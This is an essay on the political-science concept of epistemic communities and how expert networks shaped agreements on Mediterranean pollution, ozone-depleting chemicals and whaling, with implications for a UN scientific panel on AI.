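# Epistemic communities and the design of an international scientific body for AI

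## Experts, international regimes and the meaning of “epistemic community”

Governments that want common rules for a new technology have to agree about something that few of their officials understand. Ministers can seldom judge for themselves whether a reactor yields material for bombs, what a gas does in the upper atmosphere or how an artificial intelligence (AI) system will behave once millions of people use it, so they turn to specialists. Political scientists use the term “epistemic community” for a network of such specialists who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy aim. They developed the concept to explain why states with different interests sometimes settle on the same rules. Now that governments have begun to appoint international panels of AI scientists, the concept can also be used to ask when such a panel's advice is likely to lead states to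 agree.

Complaints that technology runs ahead of diplomacy are at least fifty years old. The American political scientist John Ruggie (1975) opened *International Responses to Technology* by noting frequent, loud complaints that new science was outpacing the organisations states had built to manage it. Peter Haas (1992) gathered figures on the scale of the problem in *Introduction*, the lead article in a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Around 1950, about 70 independent countries had 850 ministries between them. By 1975, 140 countries had 2,500, and much of the new work was technical. The United Nations had not kept pace. In 1986 it employed about 54,000 people, but only 4,000 to 5,000 did substantive professional work, and 13 per cent of its staff held a doctorate.

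The places where experts work have also changed. Bueger (2023) argues that the knowledge behind global governance has come in three waves, centred first on states, then on international organisations, and now on companies and their foundations, which own the knowledge they produce. In a field such as AI, governments may therefore have to seek advice from people who work for the firms they hope to regulate.

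### Regimes, assessment bodies and technical agencies

A regime is the set of principles, norms, rules and procedures that states accept in one issue area, with or without a treaty or an organisation. Ruggie described three levels at which cooperation becomes settled. The lowest is a shared way of seeing a problem, which he called an epistemic community. The middle level is the regime, in which states share expectations, rules and plans, and commit money and staff accordingly. The highest is the formal international organisation. He warned against equating cooperation with formal organisations, because some forms of cooperation coincide with a single organisation and others have none.

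Assessment bodies and technical agencies handle expert knowledge for states in different ways. An assessment body judges and summarises existing evidence for governments without making or enforcing rules. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies set up in 1988, assesses published research on climate change for its member governments. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) by resolution 79/325 in August 2025 to assess research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. A technical agency employs staff who measure, inspect or verify under rules that states have agreed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civil nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

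Ruggie's article helps explain why the difference between an assessment body and a technical agency matters to a government. When states produce knowledge together, such as statistics on overfishing, the results affect domestic policy only if someone in the country deliberately uses them. Controls on nuclear materials, however, directly concern what a state may do on its own territory. A government can therefore ignore an assessment body without much consequence, but it has stronger reasons to resist a technical agency.

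### From the thought collective to the 1992 special issue

The idea that experts think in groups is older than the term “epistemic community”. In 1935 Ludwik Fleck, a Polish microbiologist, wrote of the “thought collective”, a group whose members share a style of thinking. In 1962 the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described scientific communities as working within a paradigm, a shared body of beliefs and methods. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, credits the sociologist Burkart Holzner with the first use of “epistemic community”, in 1968. Holzner and his co-author John Marx later applied it to people who share a faith in the scientific method as a way to reach the truth.

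Ruggie brought the term into a 1975 special issue of *International Organization* that he edited with Ernst Haas. *What Made John Ruggie's World Transformation Theory and Practice Hang Together* recounts that he also introduced the concept of the international regime there. He took the word “episteme” from the philosopher Michel Foucault and used it for a dominant way of looking at social reality. His epistemic communities could grow out of technical training, a shared discipline, or bureaucratic position, so a group of officials might qualify through their jobs.

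Peter Haas, Ernst Haas's son, narrowed the concept. He objected that people can share Holzner and Marx's faith in the scientific method and still read ambiguous data in opposite ways. In his account, members of an epistemic community share a belief in particular truths, or in the usefulness of particular forms of knowledge. Ernst Haas wanted experts to test their beliefs against a reality outside the group, by standards that the wider policy world shared. Peter Haas doubted that such universal standards exist and accepted tests internal to the group. In his view, an epistemic community supplies knowledge that its members accept but that may turn out to be wrong.

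The 1992 special issue applied the concept to seven groups. Haas counted five as epistemic communities: the experts behind international policy on trade in services, nuclear arms control, whaling, food aid and the ozone layer. He called the other two “epistemic-like”: bank regulators, and the British and American economists who planned the post-war economic order.

### Haas's four-part definition

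Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge relevant to policy in that domain. Members may come from several disciplines, may never meet formally, and may all live in one country. They must share four things.

Members of an epistemic community share principled beliefs, the values that give them a reason to act on what they know. Two toxicologists may agree on how a chemical damages the liver, but they share a principled belief only if both also think governments should protect people from that damage. In his earlier work on pollution in the Mediterranean, Haas counted some natural scientists as allies of the region's ecological epistemic community rather than members. They worked alongside it and accepted some of its causal beliefs, but they did not share all of its beliefs and values.

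Causal beliefs concern what produces a problem and which actions would change it. The ozone scientists held that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. This implied that the remedy was to stop making the gases. When experts don't share a causal account, governments may have no common basis for action. Cross gives the example of cholera. Scientists long disagreed over whether a microbe or foul vapours caused it, and states adopted the first international sanitary guidelines only after the scientists agreed in the late 1890s.

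Notions of validity are the standards by which the group decides what counts as established. Experts can have the same data without sharing these standards. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, reports from her own case studies that experts in the European Union and the United States drew contrasting conclusions from the same evidence about growth hormones for livestock and about rbST, a biotechnology product that raises milk yields. Governments then used these conclusions to justify different policies. For fields that work with mathematical models, Haas suggested a fairly strict check of whether the members' models contain the same key variables and equations. Members who agree on standards can still argue fiercely, and Haas expected them to debate new findings, refine their ideas and reach a new consensus.

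The last part is a common policy enterprise. Members apply their skills to the same set of problems, presumably because they think this will improve human welfare. The services experts in the special issue, for example, worked to bring services into the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. When they began, governments did not talk about banking, insurance or telecommunications as trade.

### What other groups lack

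Many groups involved in a negotiation have some of these features, and a good way to tell them from an epistemic community is to see which ones they lack.

A discipline usually has accepted methods and some common causal ideas, but its members lack the shared principled beliefs about the issue at hand that would give them a single policy aim. Economists as a whole are a discipline in this sense, though Haas thought that the followers of John Maynard Keynes, or of one school of development economics, could form an epistemic community within it. A profession adds a code of conduct and control over who may practise. But the code governs how members treat clients and colleagues, so two doctors can follow it and still want opposite things from a health ministry.

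Interest groups have a policy aim but lack a commitment to causal beliefs that evidence could overturn. Haas's test is how people respond when evidence contradicts their beliefs. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate or suspend their advice, while lobbyists would carry on. M. J. Peterson's study of whaling in the special issue shows the contrast within one dispute. The whaling industry's managers were an economic interest group, environmentalists formed a lobbying coalition around the issue, and cetologists, the biologists who study whales, made up the epistemic community.

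Transnational advocacy networks, which campaign across borders on causes such as human rights, come closer to being epistemic communities because their members share principled beliefs and a policy aim. According to Cross, the difference is where that aim comes from. Campaigners start from ideals and may use science without sharing a standard for judging it. Experts in an epistemic community derive their policy goals from professional knowledge, and they lose their authority if an audience suspects that those goals come from somewhere else.

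Haas saw government bureaux as working largely to protect their missions and budgets. A bureau has staff, technical skill and a mandate, but its officials need not share any principled beliefs. Members of an epistemic community often take posts in bureaux, so an organisation chart is a poor guide to who belongs to the community. Haas expected these members to behave differently from their colleagues, giving their beliefs more weight than their careers or their superiors' known preferences.

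That expectation is hard to check, as the case of bank regulators shows. In *Between Power and Purpose*, Kapstein (1992) studied the central bankers who faced the international debt crisis of the early 1980s. Nobody doubted their expertise. They agreed that a run on one international bank could set off a global catastrophe and force governments to intervene on a huge scale, but at first they did not agree on what to do about it. They eventually adopted a single international standard for capital adequacy, the minimum of its own funds that a bank must hold against losses. Kapstein attributed this to the political power of the United States and Britain and the purpose they shared, and he did not claim that the central bankers were an epistemic community.

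At least at the start, the regulators lacked one item on Haas's list, a common policy enterprise. An observer who looked only for expertise and shared alarm would have found both, and might well have credited the experts with a result that owed a good deal to two strong states. The regulators did end up with a common project, but Haas gives no rule for deciding when a group becomes a community, or whether an aim counts as shared when powerful members have pressed it on the rest.

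*Understanding the epistemic sources of regulatory convergence (2026)*, a conference paper on German financial policy since the global financial crisis, argues that central banks that rely heavily on scientific research can become “unwitting agents of convergence” because of how scientific knowledge accumulates. This evidence is limited because it comes from one country. If the finding holds elsewhere, common standards of evidence can align national rules even without a common policy enterprise, and experts can influence policy without meeting all four of Haas's conditions.

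### Why an official panel may not be an epistemic community

Governments choose a panel's members and write its mandate, but neither step gives the members common beliefs. So although a resolution can create the UN AI Panel, whether an epistemic community exists within it depends on what its members have in common.

Cross notes that the European Commission often convenes groups of “wise men” to advise it, and that some of these may grow into epistemic communities. Amy Verdun argued that the Delors Committee, whose monetary experts helped prepare Europe's monetary union, was one such community. In Emanuel Adler's study of nuclear arms control, the United States government initially picked the experts. Cross sees no reason to treat officially convened communities as inferior, and official status has an advantage because the experts already have access to decision-makers.

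A panel may also contain rivals. Jeremy Youde's research on South African health policy, which Dunlop discusses, describes an epistemic community and a “counter-epistemic community” that understood AIDS in fundamentally different ways and recommended radically different policies. A panel that included both camps would have plenty of expertise but could not give joint advice. And if a government picks members to balance regions, disciplines and employers, they may share little beyond their terms of reference. Such a panel can still write a useful summary of the literature, but it would not contain an epistemic community.

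The community may also extend well beyond the panel. Haas cites Diana Crane's study of international scientific associations, which found that an “invisible college” of experts who cut across the organisations had more influence than the associations themselves. To find out what kind of group a committee is, Cross proposes interviewing its members and the people who deal with them. A researcher would ask whether the members already knew one another, trained in similar places and meet informally, and whether the committee produces more than its formal function requires.

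### Criticisms of the definition

Dunlop found 638 works, across 54 disciplines, that cite Haas's 1992 article. Few of their authors had checked whether the group they studied met the four-part test. Most used "epistemic community" as a metaphor for any experts who advise on policy. One practical reason is that the members of such a network are hard to find, harder to get access to, and hardest to get to talk frankly about their values.

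Even specialists have blurred the term's boundaries by using it loosely. In a list of the special issue's cases, Cross includes “whalers” and “central bankers” among the epistemic communities, although Peterson's community consisted of the cetologists and Kapstein did not claim that his bankers formed one. Haas is not wholly consistent either. In one passage he says that a discipline may share causal approaches and lacks only the values, but in another he names causal beliefs as part of what sets an epistemic community apart from a discipline. Dunlop complained in 2000 that Haas never said which of the four parts does most to explain what experts want. A survey by Mitchell and colleagues suggests that the question matters. According to Dunlop's summary, it found that the policy preferences of nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union varied with their country and their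 place on the left-right spectrum.

A second complaint is that research on epistemic communities focuses too heavily on natural scientists. Haas stated in 1992 that economists, engineers or members of any other profession could form an epistemic community, but researchers continued to choose mostly scientific cases, especially environmental ones. Cross thinks Haas's later writing encouraged them, because he came to stress peer review and publication as the way a community validates its knowledge. In her view, diplomats, judges, bankers and senior officers have just as good a claim to authoritative knowledge. In a note to the published version of *Rethinking epistemic communities twenty years later* (2012), she adds that politicians cannot always tell real scientists from people who only claim to be scientists. This is a fair point about who persuades politicians, but it does not address whose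 advice deserves belief, a question on which peer review has some bearing.

The way scholars find epistemic communities also risks circular reasoning. Haas suggested looking among the experts whose names recur on delegation lists, who draft background reports for intergovernmental meetings or who brief diplomats. These people already have access to governments. A researcher who starts with them and then concludes that the community had influence has largely assumed the result, and will miss equally united groups that no one invited. As safeguards, Haas proposed that scholars reconstruct members' beliefs from early publications and testimony, compare countries where the community was active with countries where it was not, and examine policy before and after its period of activity. He called this method straightforward but painstaking, and Dunlop's survey of the literature suggests that few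 scholars have followed it.

### Cross's proposal to measure cohesion

Cross wants researchers to ask how strong an epistemic community is, rather than whether one exists. She hypothesises that a more cohesive community will have more influence on policy. She proposes to judge cohesion by the group's professionalism, using four factors: how members are selected and trained, how often and how well they meet, whether they share professional norms such as procedures for reaching consensus, and whether they have a common culture, meaning a shared sense of purpose and belonging. Each factor can range from weak to strong. None is essential, and the researcher forms an overall judgement.

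Cross takes her examples from the European Union. Member states' ambassadors in Brussels work under instructions from their governments, which can punish them for deviating. But according to Cross, their common culture keeps them from bargaining hard, and they tend to persuade their own governments of the benefits of joint action. When senior military officers receive firm instructions that would break a consensus, they often skip the meeting and send a deputy to read the instructions out.

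The proposal addresses several of the complaints. A scale can include half-formed groups, such as Kapstein's regulators in the early 1980s, and experts from outside the natural sciences without making an exception for them. It also avoids the circular reasoning, because a researcher can record how members trained and how often they meet before anyone knows whether governments took their advice.

Without thresholds or weights, two researchers can disagree about the strength of the same committee. Cohesion may also be a result of influence rather than its cause, since experts whom ministers consult often will meet more and grow closer. Cross called for broad comparative studies to test her hypothesis, and a handful of European committees cannot settle it.

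The larger problem is that a community's cohesion doesn't always reflect its knowledge. Cross argues that strong social ties can help a community overcome initial disagreements on substance and so become more persuasive. This is useful for ambassadors, whose work is compromise, but it could be a fault among scientists who assess a danger, because a government needs to know whether they agree because of the evidence or because of their social ties.

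## How experts' shared knowledge comes to shape an agreement

A group of experts, however united, has little influence until governments want its advice. Haas described the path from advice to agreement as a chain of uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. Officials who do not understand a problem turn to specialists, whose explanation of its causes can change what the officials think their country should want. Some specialists then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where they can keep their explanation in use after the initial alarm has passed.

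### Uncertainty creates the demand

Haas was interested in two kinds of uncertainty. One arises when a state can reach its goal only if other states choose compatible policies. The other arises when an action has many consequences and officials can estimate only some of them. Both differ from uncertainty about whether a rival is bluffing, which a government would take to its diplomats or intelligence services. Ministers who had to decide about the ozone layer faced the two kinds Haas described. They needed to know how a physical process works, how it interacts with other processes and what each policy would probably do to it, and they could not learn this from raw measurements or political rules of thumb.

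Officials often don't notice how little they understand, and they may consult experts only after a crisis or other shock. Sometimes the experts cause the shock themselves, when a discovery reaches the newspapers. In Haas's account, a shock leaves politicians unable to tell who their allies will be or which strategy will keep them in office, and the established procedures that normally guide them may break down.

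In the 1992 special issue, some contributors drew on organisation theory and assumed that leaders defer to whoever can give credible technical advice. Others assumed that leaders defer only to advice that serves goals they already have. On the second view, a government can commission a report, quote it and do what it had already planned. Haas accepted that officials sometimes use experts this way, whether to justify a decision, to have someone to blame if it goes wrong, or to put off acting until somebody else is responsible. But he added that experts brought in for such reasons sometimes take policy in a direction their sponsors did not intend.

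### Interpretation changes what a state wants

How a government sees its interests depends partly on what it believes about causes. A coastal state that thinks the open sea carries its sewage away has little reason to build treatment plants. If its officials come to believe that the sewage stays near the country's own beaches and fisheries, the state has a reason to build them, and perhaps to ask its neighbours to do the same. According to Haas, experts can tell decision makers directly where the national interest lies, or point out the features of a problem from which decision makers can work it out for themselves.

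Experts also affect a decision by shortening the list of options. If they can show that a proposed remedy would leave the cause untouched, officials may drop it before any minister sees it. Haas connected this with Herbert Simon's observation that organisations usually settle for a policy that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. If so, the people who draw up the list have a good deal of power over the result, even though politicians make the final choice.

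A new shared understanding of causes leads to an agreement only if it gives states a reason to act together. Haas cites research on international commodity agreements, where the attempt to coordinate policy collapsed after a new consensus held that cooperation would bring no joint gains.

### Posts make the influence last

Haas wrote that ideas "would be sterile without carriers", and he expected the carriers to seek positions from which they could act. Peter and Ernst Haas (1995), in *Learning to Learn*, describe two routes to influence. A group of experts may gain control of the responsible ministry in one country, as its allies do elsewhere, and rely on those governments to persuade an international organisation. Or it may persuade the organisation's secretariat first and then influence national governments through technical and financial aid.

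Once experts hold such posts, states may keep cooperating even after the powers that first pushed for it can no longer compel anyone. Habit helps sustain this cooperation, because organisations seldom review old choices unless a crisis forces them to. It can also preserve mistakes, and Haas gives the example of the Norwegian oil ministry, which in the 1970s applied to offshore rigs the safety regulations it had earlier applied to oil tankers.

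Haas and Haas were cautious about how often the whole process succeeds. They thought an international organisation learns from experts only when a coalition of its powerful members takes up the experts' programme, and that a majority of weak states is not enough. They also noted that knowledge rarely stays consensual once it spreads beyond the group that produced it, and guessed that an international order built on consensual knowledge might remain stable for about a decade.

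### From policy innovation to persistence

In *Epistemic Communities, World Order, and the Creation of a Reflective Research Program*, Adler and Haas (1992) traced ideas through four stages. In the first, policy innovation, experts define a problem in a new way and propose a response. In the second, diffusion, the idea spreads to other countries through conferences, journals, joint research and personal contacts. In the third, selection, governments adopt one proposal and reject others. In the fourth, persistence, the adopted idea lasts, mainly through the institutions that the experts helped to create.

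Experts have most control over the first two stages and least over selection. James Sebenius, a negotiation specialist whose argument Dunlop summarises, pointed out that a community starts with a "natural coalition" of people who share its beliefs and has to bargain with others to build a winning one. Adler and Haas also thought international cooperation might depend on how far states use their power to support practices that experts have devised. Evidence that a powerful state forced an agreement through therefore does not refute the theory, because that state may have got its aims from experts.

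### How to test whether experts made a difference

Haas's safeguards against circular reasoning also help to show whether experts changed a decision. Researchers need documents from before the decision, because experts who adopted the government's position afterwards can look like experts who persuaded the government. If policy changed as much in countries where the community had no access as in countries where it did, something else probably caused the change.

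A full test also requires working out what would have happened without the community, which is the hardest part. Haas wanted researchers to name credible outcomes that the experts' influence had ruled out, and to consider other explanations for what officials did. In Dunlop's summary, Haas generally expected that policymaking without epistemic communities would follow more conventional and unreflective paths, but that is too vague to check. A usable counterfactual has to specify the rule that governments would otherwise have adopted, or the year they would have acted.

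### The Mediterranean clean-up

In 1975, sixteen coastal states and the European Community adopted the Mediterranean Action Plan, a programme to reduce pollution under the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). In 1976, governments agreed the Barcelona Convention, with protocols on dumping by ships and aircraft and on oil emergencies. In 1980, they added a more demanding protocol on pollution from land, which required governments that joined it to regulate their own factories and cities.

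Haas (1989), in *Do Regimes Matter?*, argued that the plan gave power to a group of ecological experts, who then led their governments to pursue new objectives. The experts worked as a coalition across borders, and national policies began to converge. In this account, much of the change in national policy came after the agreement, because the agreement had strengthened the experts at home.

Algeria and Egypt both fit that sequence. Algeria did not sign the convention in 1976 but joined in 1981. In 1983 it passed a national environmental law and joined the protocol on land-based pollution. Egypt ratified the convention in 1978, created an environmental agency in 1982 and joined the land-based protocol in 1983. Both were developing countries with reason to worry that pollution controls would hurt their industries.

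The dates alone do not show that experts caused the change. By Haas's own count, 118 governments, most of them outside the Mediterranean, set up agencies for the environment and natural resources between 1972 and 1982. Egypt's agency may have been part of that wider trend. A better test would compare Mediterranean states whose experts held posts in environmental agencies with those whose experts did not. Even then, a government that already wanted a cleaner sea would be more likely to appoint ecologists, so a researcher would also need to know what each government wanted before it made any appointments.

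Self-interest also helped. Adler and Haas noted that the ecological community had devised a programme broad enough for other groups to gain from supporting it. The result was a winning coalition in Sebenius's sense, which makes it harder to tell how much the experts achieved by persuasion and how much by offering something to everybody.

In *Is Science the Driving Force in the Operation of Environmental Regimes?*, Frantzi and Lovett examined whether science continued to guide the Mediterranean plan once it was running. Among other methods, they attempted a statistical analysis of the plan's own environmental data. Such data can help show whether the sea became cleaner, which a list of new laws and agencies cannot establish.

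### Ozone science and diplomacy, 1974–1987

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the hypothesis that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The inventor James Lovelock had already detected CFCs in the atmosphere, but as Haas's *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) recounts, he assumed they were inert and posed no threat. His measurements alarmed nobody until Molina and Rowland explained how the gases could destroy ozone.

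Governments responded unevenly. In March 1977, officials from 33 countries and the European Community met in Washington at a UNEP-sponsored conference. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. The European Community adopted a milder measure in 1980, capping production capacity and cutting the use of CFCs in aerosols by 30 per cent. Manufacturers found new uses for the gases, and by 1984 production in the United States and worldwide was higher than before the bans.

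The governments negotiating a treaty then split into two camps. The Toronto Group, which included the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries, wanted others to restrict aerosols. The Europeans wanted a cap on production capacity. Each side proposed roughly what it had already done at home. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore committed governments to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs.

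Two months later, Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported large seasonal losses of ozone over Antarctica. In 1986 the World Meteorological Organization published a three-volume assessment of ozone science that NASA had produced with other bodies. By then the people Haas regarded as the ozone community worked on both sides of the Atlantic. A chart based on his account, UCLouvain's *The Epistemic Community for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, lists Molina, Rowland, Farman, Paul Crutzen at the Max Planck Institute and Robert Watson at NASA. It also lists two officials at the US State Department, John Negroponte and Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators.

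In November 1986 the US State Department set out principles for a treaty that would freeze CFCs and then reduce them, eventually by nearly 95 per cent. In April 1987, UNEP brought modellers together to compare their projections for different control strategies, and the projections broadly agreed when the models used the same assumptions. In Brussels, according to *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons*, a committee of the past, present and future chairs of the environment ministers' council drew up the European position. When Britain, which opposed strong controls, rotated out of that committee, the remaining members could support stricter controls, although Britain could still block them in the full committee.

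On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It froze consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then required cuts of 20 and 50 per cent. It also froze consumption of halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals could delay compliance by ten years. The parties tightened the limits twice in the next five years.

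| Meeting | Limits on the main CFCs in industrialised countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | Freeze from 1989, 20 per cent cut from 1993, 50 per cent cut from 1998 |
| London, June 1990 | 50 per cent cut from 1995, 85 per cent from 1997, full phase-out from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 75 per cent cut from 1994, full phase-out from 1996 |

### Did the ozone scientists make the difference?

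The scientists' beliefs are easier to date than the officials', because Molina and Rowland published theirs thirteen years before the protocol. *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* includes both atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers in the community. If Benedick, the chief American negotiator, was a member, then the community influenced the American position almost by definition. A fair test would need evidence of what he believed before he took charge of the negotiations. Haas had State Department and UNEP files as well as more than 35 interviews, but he conducted the interviews between 1988 and 1990, when the treaty was already known to be a success.

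The British government resisted deep cuts in CFCs in 1987. An official scientific panel, the Stratospheric Ozone Review Group, issued reports in 1987 and 1988, and by the autumn of 1988 Margaret Thatcher had taken up the issue. In March 1989 her government held a conference in London on saving the ozone layer, and the twelve members of the European Community agreed to end the use of CFCs. Haas would expect this shift once scientists gain access to policymakers. However, ICI, the main British producer, was developing substitutes by then, so the interests of British industry had changed at about the same time.

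Haas claimed only that the community affected the timing and stringency of the rules, mainly by influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, whose actions then changed the choices facing everyone else. Without the community, the most credible outcome is the one the Europeans had been proposing, a cap on capacity or a freeze, perhaps followed by cuts some years later. The scientists' work probably helped make that position untenable, but their contribution is hard to separate from the effect of American pressure.

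### Rival explanations of the ozone treaty

*The Role of Expertise in Governance Processes* compares ozone with climate change and gives national interests and sovereignty as much weight as knowledge claims. For ozone, the most important interests are those of the United States and the firms that made CFCs.

American power explains the bargaining in 1987 well. Senators introduced bills that would have restricted imports from countries without comparable controls, and Benedick told one of the sponsors, John Chafee, when asked, that his bills had helped in the negotiations. The European exporters had good reason to avoid a trade dispute with their largest customer. But American power does not explain why an administration that generally disliked environmental regulation wanted strict limits. Haas attributes that aim to the scientists and their allies in government.

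Cost-benefit estimates offer another answer. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion over the very long run, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had cut CFCs alone, the estimated benefits would have exceeded $1.3 trillion. The agency published these figures after the signing, but White House economists had reached a similar conclusion during the talks. Such estimates explain better than anything else why the United States was willing to act even if others hesitated. They are less useful for explaining why European governments moved later, since their citizens also stood to avoid skin cancer. Economists could calculate the benefits only by relying on atmospheric scientists' projections, so this explanation also depends partly on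 experts.

The commercial argument focuses on the producers. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, stresses the technological power of companies and questions the view that regulation simply forces firms to innovate. Companies were central because ozone depletion could be addressed mainly through technology. In 1986 DuPont and its industry's lobby group accepted that governments might set international limits. A large producer could expect to earn more from new, patented substitutes than from cheap CFCs if its competitors had to switch too.

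This explains the speed of the later phase-out better than it explains the treaty's origins. DuPont had resisted regulation for most of the previous decade. In March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs, within days of a report by an international scientific panel that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere. The timing suggests that the science affected the firm's plans, or at least made delay more damaging to its reputation. Haas adds that atmospheric scientists employed by industry stuck to their conclusions even when these went against their company's immediate economic needs. Still, governments could hardly have brought the phase-out forward from 2000 to 1996 without some confidence that replacements would be available.

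### Litfin on framing

Litfin (1994), in *Ozone Discourses*, disagreed with Haas about the role of knowledge. Central to her account are "knowledge brokers", who translate research for policymakers and, in doing so, decide how to present it. The India Environment Portal review *Science Backs the Politically Correct* summarises her view: knowledge and power shape each other, so what experts agree about is only part of the explanation. The important factors are which facts the brokers show officials and what they present those facts as evidence for.

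The Antarctic ozone hole supports her argument. Existing models had not predicted it, and scientists had not yet agreed on its cause when diplomats signed the protocol in September 1987. It was October before the Harvard chemist Michael McElroy told Congress that there was no longer reason to doubt that industrial gases containing chlorine were largely responsible. But pictures of the hole had been circulating for more than a year, and they made the danger seem immediate. If the hole affected the agreement, it did so through these alarming pictures rather than through an established explanation of its cause.

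Whoever chose the modelling scenario also had a large effect on how serious the problem looked. *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* reports that the models projected ozone levels a hundred years ahead. Public health effects were 90 per cent greater when CFC emissions were assumed to grow by 2.5 per cent a year than when they were assumed to grow by 1.2 per cent. Chemists could agree entirely about the reactions and still have no professional basis for choosing between those growth rates.

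Litfin's argument is strongest for 1987 and weaker for what followed. By the time of the London and Copenhagen meetings, measurements had confirmed much of what scientists had feared, and governments tightened the rules as that evidence came in. Even in 1987, scientists agreed on the basic chemistry, and the brokers would have had little to frame without that agreement. Plausibly, consensus on causes made controls possible, and framing helped persuade governments to adopt them before scientists had explained the ozone hole.

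### The ozone treaty's assessment panels

The protocol's negotiators expected the science to change, so they wrote a review procedure into the treaty. Article 6 requires the parties to review their control measures at least every four years, beginning in 1990, on the basis of scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each review, the parties must convene panels of experts, which report back through the secretariat.

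The Montreal Protocol now has three assessment panels. The Scientific Assessment Panel covers the state of the ozone layer and the chemicals that affect it. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers how changes in the ozone layer affect health, crops and ecosystems. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel considers whether substitutes exist and what they cost, and many of its members come from companies that make or use the chemicals. If the first panel reports that a gas is dangerous, a government can ask the third whether a hospital or a refrigerator factory can do without it.

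These panels differ from most scientific advisers because their reports inform decisions that can bind governments without ratification. Under Article 2, the parties can adjust the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers. They must try to reach consensus, but as a last resort they can vote by a two-thirds majority, which since 1990 has had to include a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

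The procedure allowed the parties to tighten the limits so quickly. The first panels reported in 1989, in time for the London meeting, and new reports in 1991 preceded the Copenhagen decisions. The procedure also gives experts a lasting place in the regime, as Haas's idea of institutionalisation implies. The treaty sets a date for considering the evidence, so no one has to create a new crisis to get it onto the agenda.

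The parties still decide what to do with the advice. An essay published by E-IR argues that the protocol has more recently suffered major setbacks and come to resemble the stalled politics of climate change. Industrialised countries were due to stop using methyl bromide, a farm pesticide that destroys ozone, in 2005. For years afterwards, the parties granted exemptions, many for American growers, after the technology panel reviewed each request.

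## The limits of expert influence when policymakers are divided

The governments that sought exemptions for methyl bromide disagreed with others about how much growers should have to give up, not about whether it destroys ozone. Haas's theory works best when ministers do not understand a problem, and less well when they understand it but want different things.

The theory depends on four premises: decision makers are uncertain, experts agree, those experts have access to decision makers, and governments can change how they see their interests. All four held reasonably well in the ozone negotiations by September 1987, but in other cases at least one has often failed.

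### What follows when a premise fails

Officials who are sure of what they want need experts only to carry it out or defend it. Officials may also become surer of what they want during a negotiation. Haas cites early studies of technical cooperation in which governments grew less willing to coordinate as they learned the political drawbacks. An official who starts out uncertain about both the problem and the drawbacks of solving it may lose interest once the drawbacks are clear.

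When experts disagree, officials can choose between them. Haas observed that governments tend to settle an issue on its political merits when the evidence is ambiguous and experts have split into factions. He added that scientists who work in a bureaucracy can also face pressure from it.

Even when experts agree, their advice may not reach the people it affects. Gambell (1993), who served as secretary of the International Whaling Commission (IWC), gives an example in *International Management of Whales and Whaling*. The IWC sets catch limits for its member states, and from 1972 its scientists voiced concern about the hunting of bowhead whales by Alaska Native communities. The US government did not pass this concern on to the communities until 1977, after the IWC had decided to ban the hunt.

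If a government's interests are fixed, more knowledge only helps it to pursue them. In the 1960s the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) helped the International Whaling Commission estimate whale stocks. The FAO's representative warned that the organization would stop cooperating if governments merely used the findings to deplete the stocks more efficiently, according to *The Effectiveness of the International Whaling Commission* (Andresen, 1993).

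Some of these failures have remedies. A crisis may make officials uncertain again, further research may lead experts to agree, and a treaty can give experts access. None of these remedies helps much when governments want incompatible things, so the premise about interests matters most when policymakers are divided.

### Divisions between governments, within them and among experts

Governments can accept the same facts and still disagree about aims or costs. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed about nuclear physics but not about the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy. When a dispute is mainly about costs, governments can bargain over compensation, deadlines or shares. Experts can estimate what each offer is worth, but they cannot use their expertise to determine which one is fair.

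A single government may also be divided. Haas notes that many foreign ministries resisted attempts by technical ministries to take over part of their work. Experts may therefore win over an environment ministry while another department represents the country abroad.

The bowhead hunt divided the United States because the government wanted to conserve whales but also had to answer to its whalers. In 1977 scientists estimated that 600 to 2,000 bowheads remained, down from at least 11,700 in 1850. Hunters struck but lost 79 whales that year, up from 10 in 1973. After the International Whaling Commission (IWC) banned the hunt, the whalers formed the Alaska Eskimo Whaling Commission, went to court and lobbied until the US government pressed for a quota. The journal article *Whaling* reports that the IWC then allowed hunters to strike 27 bowheads or land 18, at American insistence, although its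 Scientific Committee had recommended a quota of zero.

In 1979 the IWC convened panels of experts on wildlife, nutrition and culture. Gambell reports their conclusion that, in biological terms, a complete halt to the bowhead hunt would give the whales the best prospect of recovery. They also found that other foods could replace bowhead meat without harming the hunters' diet, but that ending the hunt would significantly affect the culture of the whaling communities. These findings were compatible, but they did not settle whether the hunt should continue, because someone still had to decide how much risk to the whales was acceptable for the sake of the communities' way of life.

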